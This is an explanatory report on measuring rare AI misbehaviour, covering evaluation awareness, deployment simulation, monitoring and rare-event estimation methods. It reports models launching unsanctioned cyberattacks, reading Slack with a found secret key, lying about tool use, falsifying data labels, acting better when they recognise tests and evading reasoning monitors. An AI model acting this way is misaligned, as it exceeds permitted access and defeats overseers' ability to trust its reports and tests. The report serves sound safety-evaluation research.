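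In AISI's test, other language models simulated the internet and everything on it, so no real software was harmed. The scenarios were difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI used the highest reasoning effort and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It thinks these classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026).

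The task's wording also had a large effect. The system card reports that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI used more than one set of scenarios, which may be why 12% is so far below 29.2%. Astra often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, whereas a human supervisor might have refused.

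The 29.2% is evidence that Astra can behave this way, and that it did so more often than its predecessors under the same conditions. Nobody can convert that figure into the share of Astra's real working sessions that end in an attack without knowing how often real work resembles the test.

Test conditions can make a model look more or less capable than it would be in real use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thought better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the attacks.

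### When the model recognises a test

Test results can also differ from real use because the model recognises some tests and behaves differently in them, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a model violates a constraint in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 0.5%. If it recognises 99%, the measured rate is 0.01%, and 3,000 tests would most likely contain no violations. A sample of 30 million tests would measure the 0.01% rate very precisely, but the rate in real use would still be close to 1%. None of the confidence bounds in this report corrects for this difference, although they all tighten as the sample grows.

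Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before it answered, both for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how others might grade or oversee the answer. The replayed conversations in the table are real ones in which the model wrote a new final answer.

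| What GPT-5.2 worked on | Labelled a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

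The labels also give a minimum for the total variation distance, which is at least as large as the difference in probability for any set of conversations. The detector labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from every traditional evaluation in the study and 5.4% of the real ones, so the distance is at least 0.93. The total variation bound is then nearly useless, since it would allow violations in 93% of real conversations even after a clean test. That is far too pessimistic as a prediction. The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, which may have no effect on whether the model misbehaves.

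The measures also give conflicting results. The detector identified every SWE-Bench run as a test, but GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test during a SWE-Bench run. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. It may also notice the test without writing about it, and a search of its written reasoning would then miss that it had noticed.

Newer models mention being tested more often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, which gives a narrow 95% binomial interval of 0.10% to 0.27%. But Apollo does not regard the low rates in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of Astra's high awareness of being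 tested and the short time Apollo had for testing.

These figures measure how common awareness is, not whether it changes behaviour. To find out whether it does, experimenters have to add or remove the awareness while keeping the rest of the test unchanged. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, did this by intervening on the models' written reasoning, and found that awareness of a test made covert rule-breaking less common and unawareness made it more common. Anthropic reported a similar experiment in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed internal activity patterns that they associated with recognising a test, and misbehaviour became more common in some tests. Such interventions can disturb more than the awareness, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is towards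 making test results look too good.

Comparisons without an intervention are weaker evidence. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on replayed programming tasks and found that Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's advantage, though unstated awareness still might. The same system card reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

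Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it believes nothing around it is real. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that the targets are fake, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. Some incidents have also involved real targets. AISI gave agents live internet access during tests in July 2026 and later identified 19 unsanctioned events. According to OpenAI, two of them involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

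### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to take the test inputs from real use. Developers have done this for years, but they usually pick conversations in which earlier models failed, to check whether known problems have improved. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* draws conversations at random instead. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything up to and including each message.
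2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and add any that matter to the list of known ones.
4. Fix a grader for each kind, and use the share of answers it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

They tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with account details removed. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. However, they had changed the procedure after the model's release, so these were not strictly advance forecasts. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

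Across all the models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Among the kinds of forbidden content whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7. As the table shows, the replayed conversations were also about as hard to recognise as real conversations were.

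A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, did nearly as well as the simulation. It had a smaller error for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the simulation was no better on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance. But the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half. Developers most want to know about these kinds, but nobody knows before release which they will be.

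The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The inputs then matched real use, so any remaining difference came from the replay software, including its imitation of the tools. The software caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the largest would have been about a factor of 2.5. For these forecasts, at least, reproducing the model's environment accurately mattered more than choosing representative prompts.

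All of these comparisons use the same graders before and after release. A grader that always misses half of the violations would halve both the forecast and the outcome, so the forecast would still look accurate. The results therefore show how well the method predicts what the graders will flag, not how well it predicts the true violation rate.

The sample also excludes business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The new model writes only one answer per conversation, so the method cannot show how users would react to that answer. OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

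Outsiders can't sample the company's private conversations, but they can try the method on public ones. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are fairly good for conversations at least a year older than the models, but too imprecise to support a claim about a small violation rate.

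### Making the tools realistic

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the new model may take actions that the old one didn't. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. To make these more realistic, they gave it the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. They then asked a judge model to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Perfect imitation would give 50%.

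OpenAI used the method on Astra before release, with 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). In one case, Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. These rates are hundreds of times lower than AISI's 29.2%. The two tests count different things, but much of the gap probably comes from using ordinary work instead of scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. OpenAI treats the results as a sign of risk within the company, because its customers use the model differently from its staff.

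This simulation was less convincing than the one in the paper. The judge mistook simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for a mixture of models in the paper. A newer model may recognise a simulation that its predecessor couldn't distinguish from real use.

AISI's paper also describes making the simulation more realistic by adjusting the auditing model that runs it. The adjusted model more often detects when the tested model has found an inaccuracy, then goes back and writes a better response. This removes mistakes that the tested model mentions, but not those it detects without mentioning.

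### Monitoring after release

Once people are using the model, testers can sample the deployment distribution directly. For Astra, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use that involves tools. If a model handled a million conversations in a day, and a perfect grader checked them all and found no violations, testers could bound the model's violation rate at three in a million.

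Violations found in real use have already affected real people. A developer can reduce the harm by releasing the model to a small group first, but that group's violation rate applies to other users only if the group is a random sample of all users. Volunteers and selected business customers probably use the model differently from most people. Jones and colleagues also point out that data from a trial release does not account for changes in use over time.

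Monitoring can also miss violations. OpenAI's monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and the system card reports that Astra can sometimes evade such monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI has mostly seen this in tests that ask for evasion, and expects monitoring to catch many severe actions even without the reasoning. Subtler violations are harder to catch because deliberately poor work may look the same as an honest mistake, and a monitor that cannot rely on the reasoning would then count no violation.

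## How can violations too rare to appear in a sample be measured?

Three million clean tests are enough to show that a violation rate is below one in a million, but estimating a rate of that size takes many more. If the true rate is $p$ and the tester runs $n$ independent tests, the standard error of the estimate, as a share of $p$, is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

A relative error of 10% requires about 100 violations, and $n$ tests at a violation rate of $p$ produce $np$ violations on average. At a rate of one in a million, that takes about 100 million tests. At one in a billion, it takes about 100 billion, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure as the reason for avoiding plain sampling.

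Importance sampling and multilevel splitting, two techniques from statistics, reduce the amount of testing needed to measure rare violations. Both produce violations far more often than ordinary testing would, then correct the estimate to account for the higher rate.

### Importance sampling

Take a fixed prompt, and let $P(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$. Let $v(y)$ be 1 if the answer is a violation and 0 if it is not. The elicitation probability is the sum of $P(y)v(y)$ over all answers, and multiplying and dividing each term by another distribution $Q(y)$ does not change it:

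$$p = \sum_y P(y)\,v(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,v(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from $Q$, the *proposal distribution*. A tester can therefore sample from $Q$ instead of $P$, provided each violation gets the weight $w(y) = P(y)/Q(y)$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,v(y_i)$$

This estimate is right on average as long as $Q$ can produce every violation that $P$ can. A violating answer that is 5,000 times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$ counts as 1/5,000 of a violation.

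Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, and a proposal makes every violating answer exactly 5,000 times as likely, so that it violates the constraint half the time. About 50 of 100 samples will be violations, each with a weight of 0.0002, and the estimate is $50 \times 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001$. Only the number of violations is uncertain. Like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, it is typically 50 give or take 5, so the relative error is 10%. Plain sampling would need a million answers for the same precision.

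Real proposals make some violations much more likely and others only a little, so the weights vary. If a share $b$ of the proposal's samples are violations, and $D$ is the variance of their weights divided by the square of their average weight, then the squared relative error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-b}{b} + \frac{D}{b}\right]$$

Yang and colleagues call the first term event scarcity and the second weight dispersion. In the example, $b$ is one half and $D$ is zero, which gives $1/n$. Making violations more common reduces the first term but often increases the second.

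Dispersion is especially hard to control in text. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight of an answer is a product with one factor per token. If each factor is only 1.1, the product over 200 tokens is about 190 million.

### A stable estimate at half the true rate

Suppose that half the violations in the example give the forbidden instructions directly and the other half put them in a story. The proposal still violates the constraint half the time, but only by giving the instructions directly. These direct violations have a total probability of 1 in 20,000 under the original model and one half under the proposal, so each has a weight of 0.0001. An estimate from 100 samples is then about 0.00005, which is half the true rate.

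The estimate is half the true value, and nothing in the results indicates a problem. The weights are all equal, the calculated error is 10%, and repeating the experiment gives nearly the same answer. With 10,000 samples, the calculated error falls to 1%, but the estimate is still half the true value.

This proposal breaks the rule that $Q$ must be able to produce every violation, but following the rule hardly helps in practice. If the proposal produces a story violation once in a million samples, those violations have an average weight of 50. About 9,999 experiments in 10,000 will contain none and give an estimate of half the true rate, while the remaining one will give an estimate of about 50%. The average of these estimates is correct, but a tester who runs one experiment will almost certainly get the wrong answer.

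The usual diagnostic for importance sampling is the *effective sample size*:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size expresses uneven weights as an equivalent number of equal ones. For fifty equal weights, it is 50. If 49 weights are 1 and the last is 50, it is about 4, a sign that the estimate depends mostly on one answer.

The formula uses only the weights in the sample. In the example, all 50 observed violations have equal weights, so the effective sample size among violations is 50, the maximum possible. Yang and colleagues state that observed weights cannot show that a proposal covers violations it has not produced, and that $D$ can be arbitrarily large while the effective sample size stays high. Including the compliant answers doesn't help much. The weights of all samples should average 1, and here they average 0.99995 because the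 story violations are missing, but this difference is far smaller than the random error in the average, which is about 0.1.

A tester can build several proposals in different ways and compare the resulting estimates. If the estimates disagree, the lower ones have probably missed some violations. Agreement doesn't show that the estimates are complete, because they may all have missed the same violations.

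### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 for estimating how many particles get through a barrier, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in 2018. It uses the score $s(x)$ from the first section, which grows as the network does worse and reaches zero at a violation. With rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, and $L_0 = -\infty$,

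$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

The version that Webb and colleagues use chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw $N$ random inputs and compute the score of each.
2. Set the first level so that a tenth of the inputs reach it.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ inputs again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level. A further accept-or-reject rule keeps the inputs distributed as the original distribution would have them above that level.
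5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level until a tenth of the inputs are violations.
6. Multiply the shares together.

A probability of one in a million takes six levels of 0.1 each. With 1,000 independent samples per level, the squared relative error of each share is $0.9/(0.1 \times 1{,}000) = 0.009$. These errors add up to 0.054 over the six levels, so the relative error of the final estimate is the square root, about 23%. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million tests to achieve the same relative error.

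Comparing 6,000 samples with 18.5 million overstates the advantage of splitting. The samples are not independent, because they descend from shared ancestors and stay similar to them unless step 4 moves them far enough. Each move also requires another run of the network. Webb and colleagues usually took 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per sample, or 10 million runs between one level and the next. For a one-in-a-million event, that comes to about 50 million runs, compared with 185 million for plain sampling at the same nominal error. The advantage grows quickly for rarer events. At one in a trillion, splitting would take about 110 million runs and plain sampling over 90 trillion.

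If no violation exists, the levels approach zero but never reach it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a rate of zero, which does not prove that the network complies.

Splitting also needs a score that rises on the way to a violation. If the only score is the grader's yes or no, there are no intermediate levels, and the method reduces to plain sampling. A misleading score is worse. The island network from the first section violates its constraint only on a tiny square near the centre, with a rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose its output elsewhere rises smoothly to 1.4 at the right-hand edge, just under the limit of 1.5. There is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 initial inputs lands on the island. If none does, the highest scores are all near the right-hand edge, so the surviving inputs gather there. Small steps are very unlikely to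 move them to the island, and the method reports a rate of zero.

In principle, long enough chains of moves would solve this, since they would eventually visit every region above the level in the right proportions. A chain *mixes* well if it does this quickly. Slow mixing can bias the estimate without warning, much as an incomplete proposal can in importance sampling.

The main test by Webb and colleagues used a small network that decides whether two cars will collide. It came with 500 constraints, and earlier work had proved that the network could violate 172 of them and not the other 328. Splitting found violations of all 172 in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling, with 10 billion inputs and about 3 minutes per constraint, found no violations for 8 of the 172. Both methods correctly reported a rate of zero for the other 328. The two methods gave nearly the same rates where violations were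 common enough for plain sampling to measure accurately, above about 3 in 10 million.

The method also worked on image classifiers, including one with about 2 million parameters, where an estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and plain sampling took an hour. Networks that take larger images needed more moves per sample. One experiment followed a digit classifier through training meant to protect it against small changes to the image. The violation rate fell for changes of up to 0.2 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data. A test that only checks whether violations exist could not have measured either trend.

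### Varying the answer to a fixed prompt

Most rare-event methods for language models vary either the prompt or the answer, but not both. Methods that keep the prompt fixed and vary the answer estimate the elicitation probability.

Angell and colleagues first used plain sampling to show that one answer per prompt misses many violations. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no wording meant to trick the model, to five open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

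| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can depend on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B appeared safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

Some of the increase may come from the grader, a small language model, because occasional false flags add up over 10,000 answers. The results for Olmo suggest a false-positive rate of at most about one in 50,000, if the errors are spread evenly over the requests. But a grader's error rate can depend on which model it is grading, so the Olmo results can't show how much of Llama's 74% is real.

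Sampling ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used altered copies of each model as proposals for importance sampling. They compared the model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to find a pattern associated with refusing, then partly removed that pattern while the model wrote, which made it refuse less often. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they could blend the altered copy's next-token probabilities with the original model's, or let the copy write only the first few tokens and have the original finish. Every token written by the original contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight. They used a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to apply each adjustment.

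The method generally produced the same estimates as plain sampling from 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, while a plain sample of that size would usually contain no violations. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, each tested with 20 harmless but leading questions. It helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

The comparison can't show how well the method works on much rarer violations. The plain estimates used 10,000 answers, so the smallest nonzero value they could give was 1 in 10,000, and a single violation is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 560 in a million. Angell and colleagues left out of the comparison any requests for which plain sampling found no violations. Some of their importance-sampling estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. That estimate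 could be correct, or the altered model may have failed to produce the violating answers that contribute most to the true rate.

They did check some estimates in the other direction. When rewording a request sharply raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer, plain sampling on the new wording produced harmful answers sooner. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimate for Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

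#### Training the proposal

Angell and colleagues' method needs some violations to tune the altered model, and those are hard to get when violations are extremely rare. Yang and colleagues' method, *Iterative Unalignment*, trains the proposal without them. It repeatedly adjusts the weights (here, the numbers inside the network) of a copy of the model to increase a *surrogate*, a signal that tends to rise as violations become more likely. A penalty for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities keeps the copy from concentrating on a few easy violations. Training adjusts the penalty's strength according to the effective sample size. Fresh answers from the trained copy then go into the usual importance-sampling formula.

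The surrogate doesn't have to identify violations exactly. If the violation is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the surrogate could be the probability that the agent writes a delete command. Some of the resulting runs would lack the permissions and count as zero, which wastes samples but causes no bias. A surrogate that ignores some kinds of violation is more dangerous, because the proposal may then miss them, as in the story example, and the penalty can't restore them.

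Yang and colleagues tested the method on events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. In most of the tests, the event was the appearance of a particular token in the output. Plain sampling would almost never draw a token with a probability of one in a billion, but the model assigns it a probability at every step, whether or not it is drawn. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over ordinary outputs, gives an accurate reference value. The relative error was about 1% for the rarest events.

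The evaluation covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs from GPT-2, the method, once trained, needed about 1,100 outputs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling needed 92 million. Training is compute-intensive and used 38,400 outputs per event, but the method still took about 950 times less compute overall.

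A factor of ten is a loose standard, though it may be enough to decide whether a risk deserves attention. It also allows the remaining 5% of estimates to be wrong by any amount. Yang and colleagues chose it because the average squared error depends heavily on extreme overestimates, which are too rare to show up reliably in a limited number of repetitions.

The advantage shrank on harder events. When three given words had to appear in order, the method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but at most 35 times less compute once training was included. When the words could appear in any order, it needed at most 196 times fewer samples and 11 times less compute. For more common events, the method was less efficient than plain sampling. At a probability of about 1 in 400, it used about 60 times as much compute. For the ordered words, the two methods used equal compute at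 a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000.

These experiments are the best evidence that importance sampling can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion on a language model, but the events were word choices in short texts, and the surrogates suited them well. A harmful act by an agent may involve thousands of tokens and have no obvious surrogate. Yang and colleagues say their evaluation still lacks realistic failures with known probabilities.

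#### Editing an answer step by step

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from physics that needs no altered model. They choose a numerical score $\phi(y)$ for a whole answer and define a *tilted* distribution that favours low or high scores, depending on the sign of $\lambda$:

$$P_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}\,P(y)$$

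One way to sample answers with unusual scores is to start with an ordinary answer, cut it at some point and write a new ending, then accept or reject the new version according to a rule that takes the change in score into account. Repeating this many times gradually leads to answers that have unusual scores but are otherwise typical of the model.

The constant $Z(\lambda)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is unknown, so Dorman and colleagues sample at several values of $\lambda$, from no tilt to a strong one, and estimate all the constants together. Samples from neighbouring values overlap, which connects the rare answers to the common ones much as the levels do in splitting. The final weights depend only on the scores and the estimated constants.

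They applied this to TinyStories-8M, a model trained on simple children's stories, and asked how often it writes something very hard to read. They also scored text by its probability. They chose these scores because neither requires specialist knowledge of AI safety, and the model was small enough for them to generate millions of samples.

Changing the ending of one answer at a time makes it hard to reach violations that look nothing like the current answer. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their single-token events, it was accurate for moderately rare ones but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. They chose the events and gave the method 1.38 times the compute of their own, including training, so the result doesn't show that it would do as badly on the smoothly varying scores it was designed for.

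### Varying the prompt

Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, applies splitting to prompts by generating each prompt from a list of 200 random numbers. It takes splitting's small random steps in these numbers because it is unclear what a small step from one sentence to another would be. Small changes to the numbers tend to change only some of the prompt's 40 tokens. RareTrap scores each prompt by the length of the model's answer or the amount of repetition in it, which users can measure without access to the model's internals.

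The first level uses 1,000 prompts. Each later level keeps the top 100 and generates 900 new prompts from them, so reaching four levels takes 3,700 answers. This takes far less computation than the work on small networks, which used a thousand moves per sample, but the samples probably depend on one another more.

Eshra and colleagues estimated how often two commercial models would write at least 20,000 tokens in response to prompts built from the vocabulary of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. They estimated 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning settings. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text. If the samples were independent, the 0.03% estimate would have a relative error of about 17%, and plain sampling would need about 100,000 answers to reach the same precision.

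According to the abstract, RareTrap can estimate probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations, but estimates that use only 200 involve no splitting. The procedure starts with 200 random prompts and stops there if at least 20 cause the behaviour, which happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. In all four cases where the paper compares splitting with plain sampling, the average of five runs agreed with plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events. They also note that ties, such as several answers of the same length, can bias the levels.

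More fundamentally, the rates apply only to artificial prompts. Claude's provider blocked 73% of them with a safety filter, which would be an unusually high share for prompts from ordinary users. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of severe repetition was 5.0% with one small model's vocabulary and 0.09% with another's.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use a different method to avoid moving between sentences. They estimate the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. The model computes a logit for every token from a list of numbers called its final activations. The event occurs when the target's logit exceeds all the others, so the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit provides a graded score. Their method, GA-AMLS, applies splitting to the activations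 instead of the text and uses gradients to choose the moves. Each move takes little compute because it requires only the last step of the model's computation.

Importance sampling over inputs often fails to find any input that produces the rarest tokens, and then gives an estimate of zero. Splitting on activations largely avoids this, but it requires a distribution over activations, and nobody has a formula for the true one. Parulekar and Liu fit an approximate distribution to activations from ordinary inputs. If the approximation is poor far from typical values, where the rare events are, the estimate will be wrong even if the splitting works well. The method may also visit activations that no real input would produce.

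They tested models of one, two and four layers on events with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They mainly compared GA-AMLS with the strongest activation-based method from an earlier study by the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, GA-AMLS was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating may be the better kind of error for someone deciding whether a system is safe to release.

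### Prompts, answers and access to the weights

When a model's answers are random, a method that varies only the prompt or only the answer can miss most of the violations. Chatbot A from the first section has an elicitation probability of 0.001 on every prompt. With greedy decoding, it might never violate the constraint, and a method that varies only the prompt would find no violations. Chatbot B violates the constraint only on one prompt in 10,000, so a small sample of prompts will probably miss its violations, however well the tester estimates each elicitation probability.

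A tester can combine the two by drawing random prompts and using importance sampling on the answers to each. This works well for a model like A but is no better than plain sampling at finding B's bad prompt. (Extrapolating from the highest probabilities in the sample is another option, with its own assumptions.)

The methods also differ in what the tester must have access to.

| Method | What varies | What leads it to violations | Access needed |
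|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | Input | The margin | Output scores |
| Angell and colleagues | Answer | A copy that refuses less | Weights |
| Yang and colleagues | Answer | A surrogate | Weights, for training |
| Dorman and colleagues | Answer | A score for the whole answer | Ability to continue a partial answer |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt | Length or repetition | Prompts and answers only |
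| Parulekar and Liu | Activations, standing in for prompts | A token's logit | Weights and activations |

The entry for Dorman and colleagues assumes that the model itself writes the new endings and that the score can be computed from the text. A score based on the text's probability would also require the model's token probabilities.

Developers can use any of these methods on their own models. An outside tester who can only send prompts and read answers can use only RareTrap, or the method of Dorman and colleagues if the provider lets users supply the beginning of an answer. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might work without the weights, using only the model's token probabilities and the ability to supply the beginning of an answer. Until someone builds such a proposal, outsiders will mostly depend on the developer to estimate very small elicitation probabilities or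 give them the weights.

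## Can the rate be estimated before any violation has been seen?

Importance sampling and splitting measure rare violations by producing them, and if they produce none, the estimate is zero. Extrapolation can give an estimate even when no violation has been seen. The tester measures a quantity that varies by degree on inputs where the model behaves well, finds a pattern in the measurements, and extends it to the point where violations would begin. The pattern can be a trend across prompts, extended from the riskiest in a small test to the riskiest in a large deployment, or it can come from the network's internal values.

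### Extending a line through the riskiest prompts

Suppose a tester measures the elicitation probability of 1,000 random prompts. The highest is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million, so none of these prompts is dangerous. But a deployment of 100,000 prompts will almost certainly include some that are riskier than any the tester measured. Jones and colleagues try to forecast how much riskier those prompts will be.

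Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. In the example, $Q(100)$ is about $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is about $10^{-4}$. Extending the probabilities directly doesn't work, because a hundredfold rise for every tenfold increase in $n$ would give 1% at 10,000 prompts, 100% at 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% after that. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability into a score,

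$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises with $p$ and can take any value, positive or negative. They assume that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line:

$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the left side equals $-\log n$ at that score, so

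$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The paper prints $\log n - b$ here, which is a sign slip. In the example, $a$ is −5.68 and $b$ is −19.5, and the printed formula would give the 1-in-100 prompt an elicitation probability of 99% instead of one in a million. Converting the correct score back into a probability gives

$$-\log Q(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

So $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same proportion every time $n$ grows tenfold. In the example, it shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4 in base-10 logarithms, and the forecast is that it will keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase.

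| One prompt in | $-\log_{10} p$ | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% | forecast |

A few prompts strongly influence the result. If the riskiest test prompt had an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, $-\log Q(n)$ would halve at every step, and the forecasts for 10,000 and 100,000 prompts would be 3% and 18%. Fitting the line to ten prompts instead of two reduces this effect, but the ten highest of 1,000 random prompts still vary a good deal between samples.

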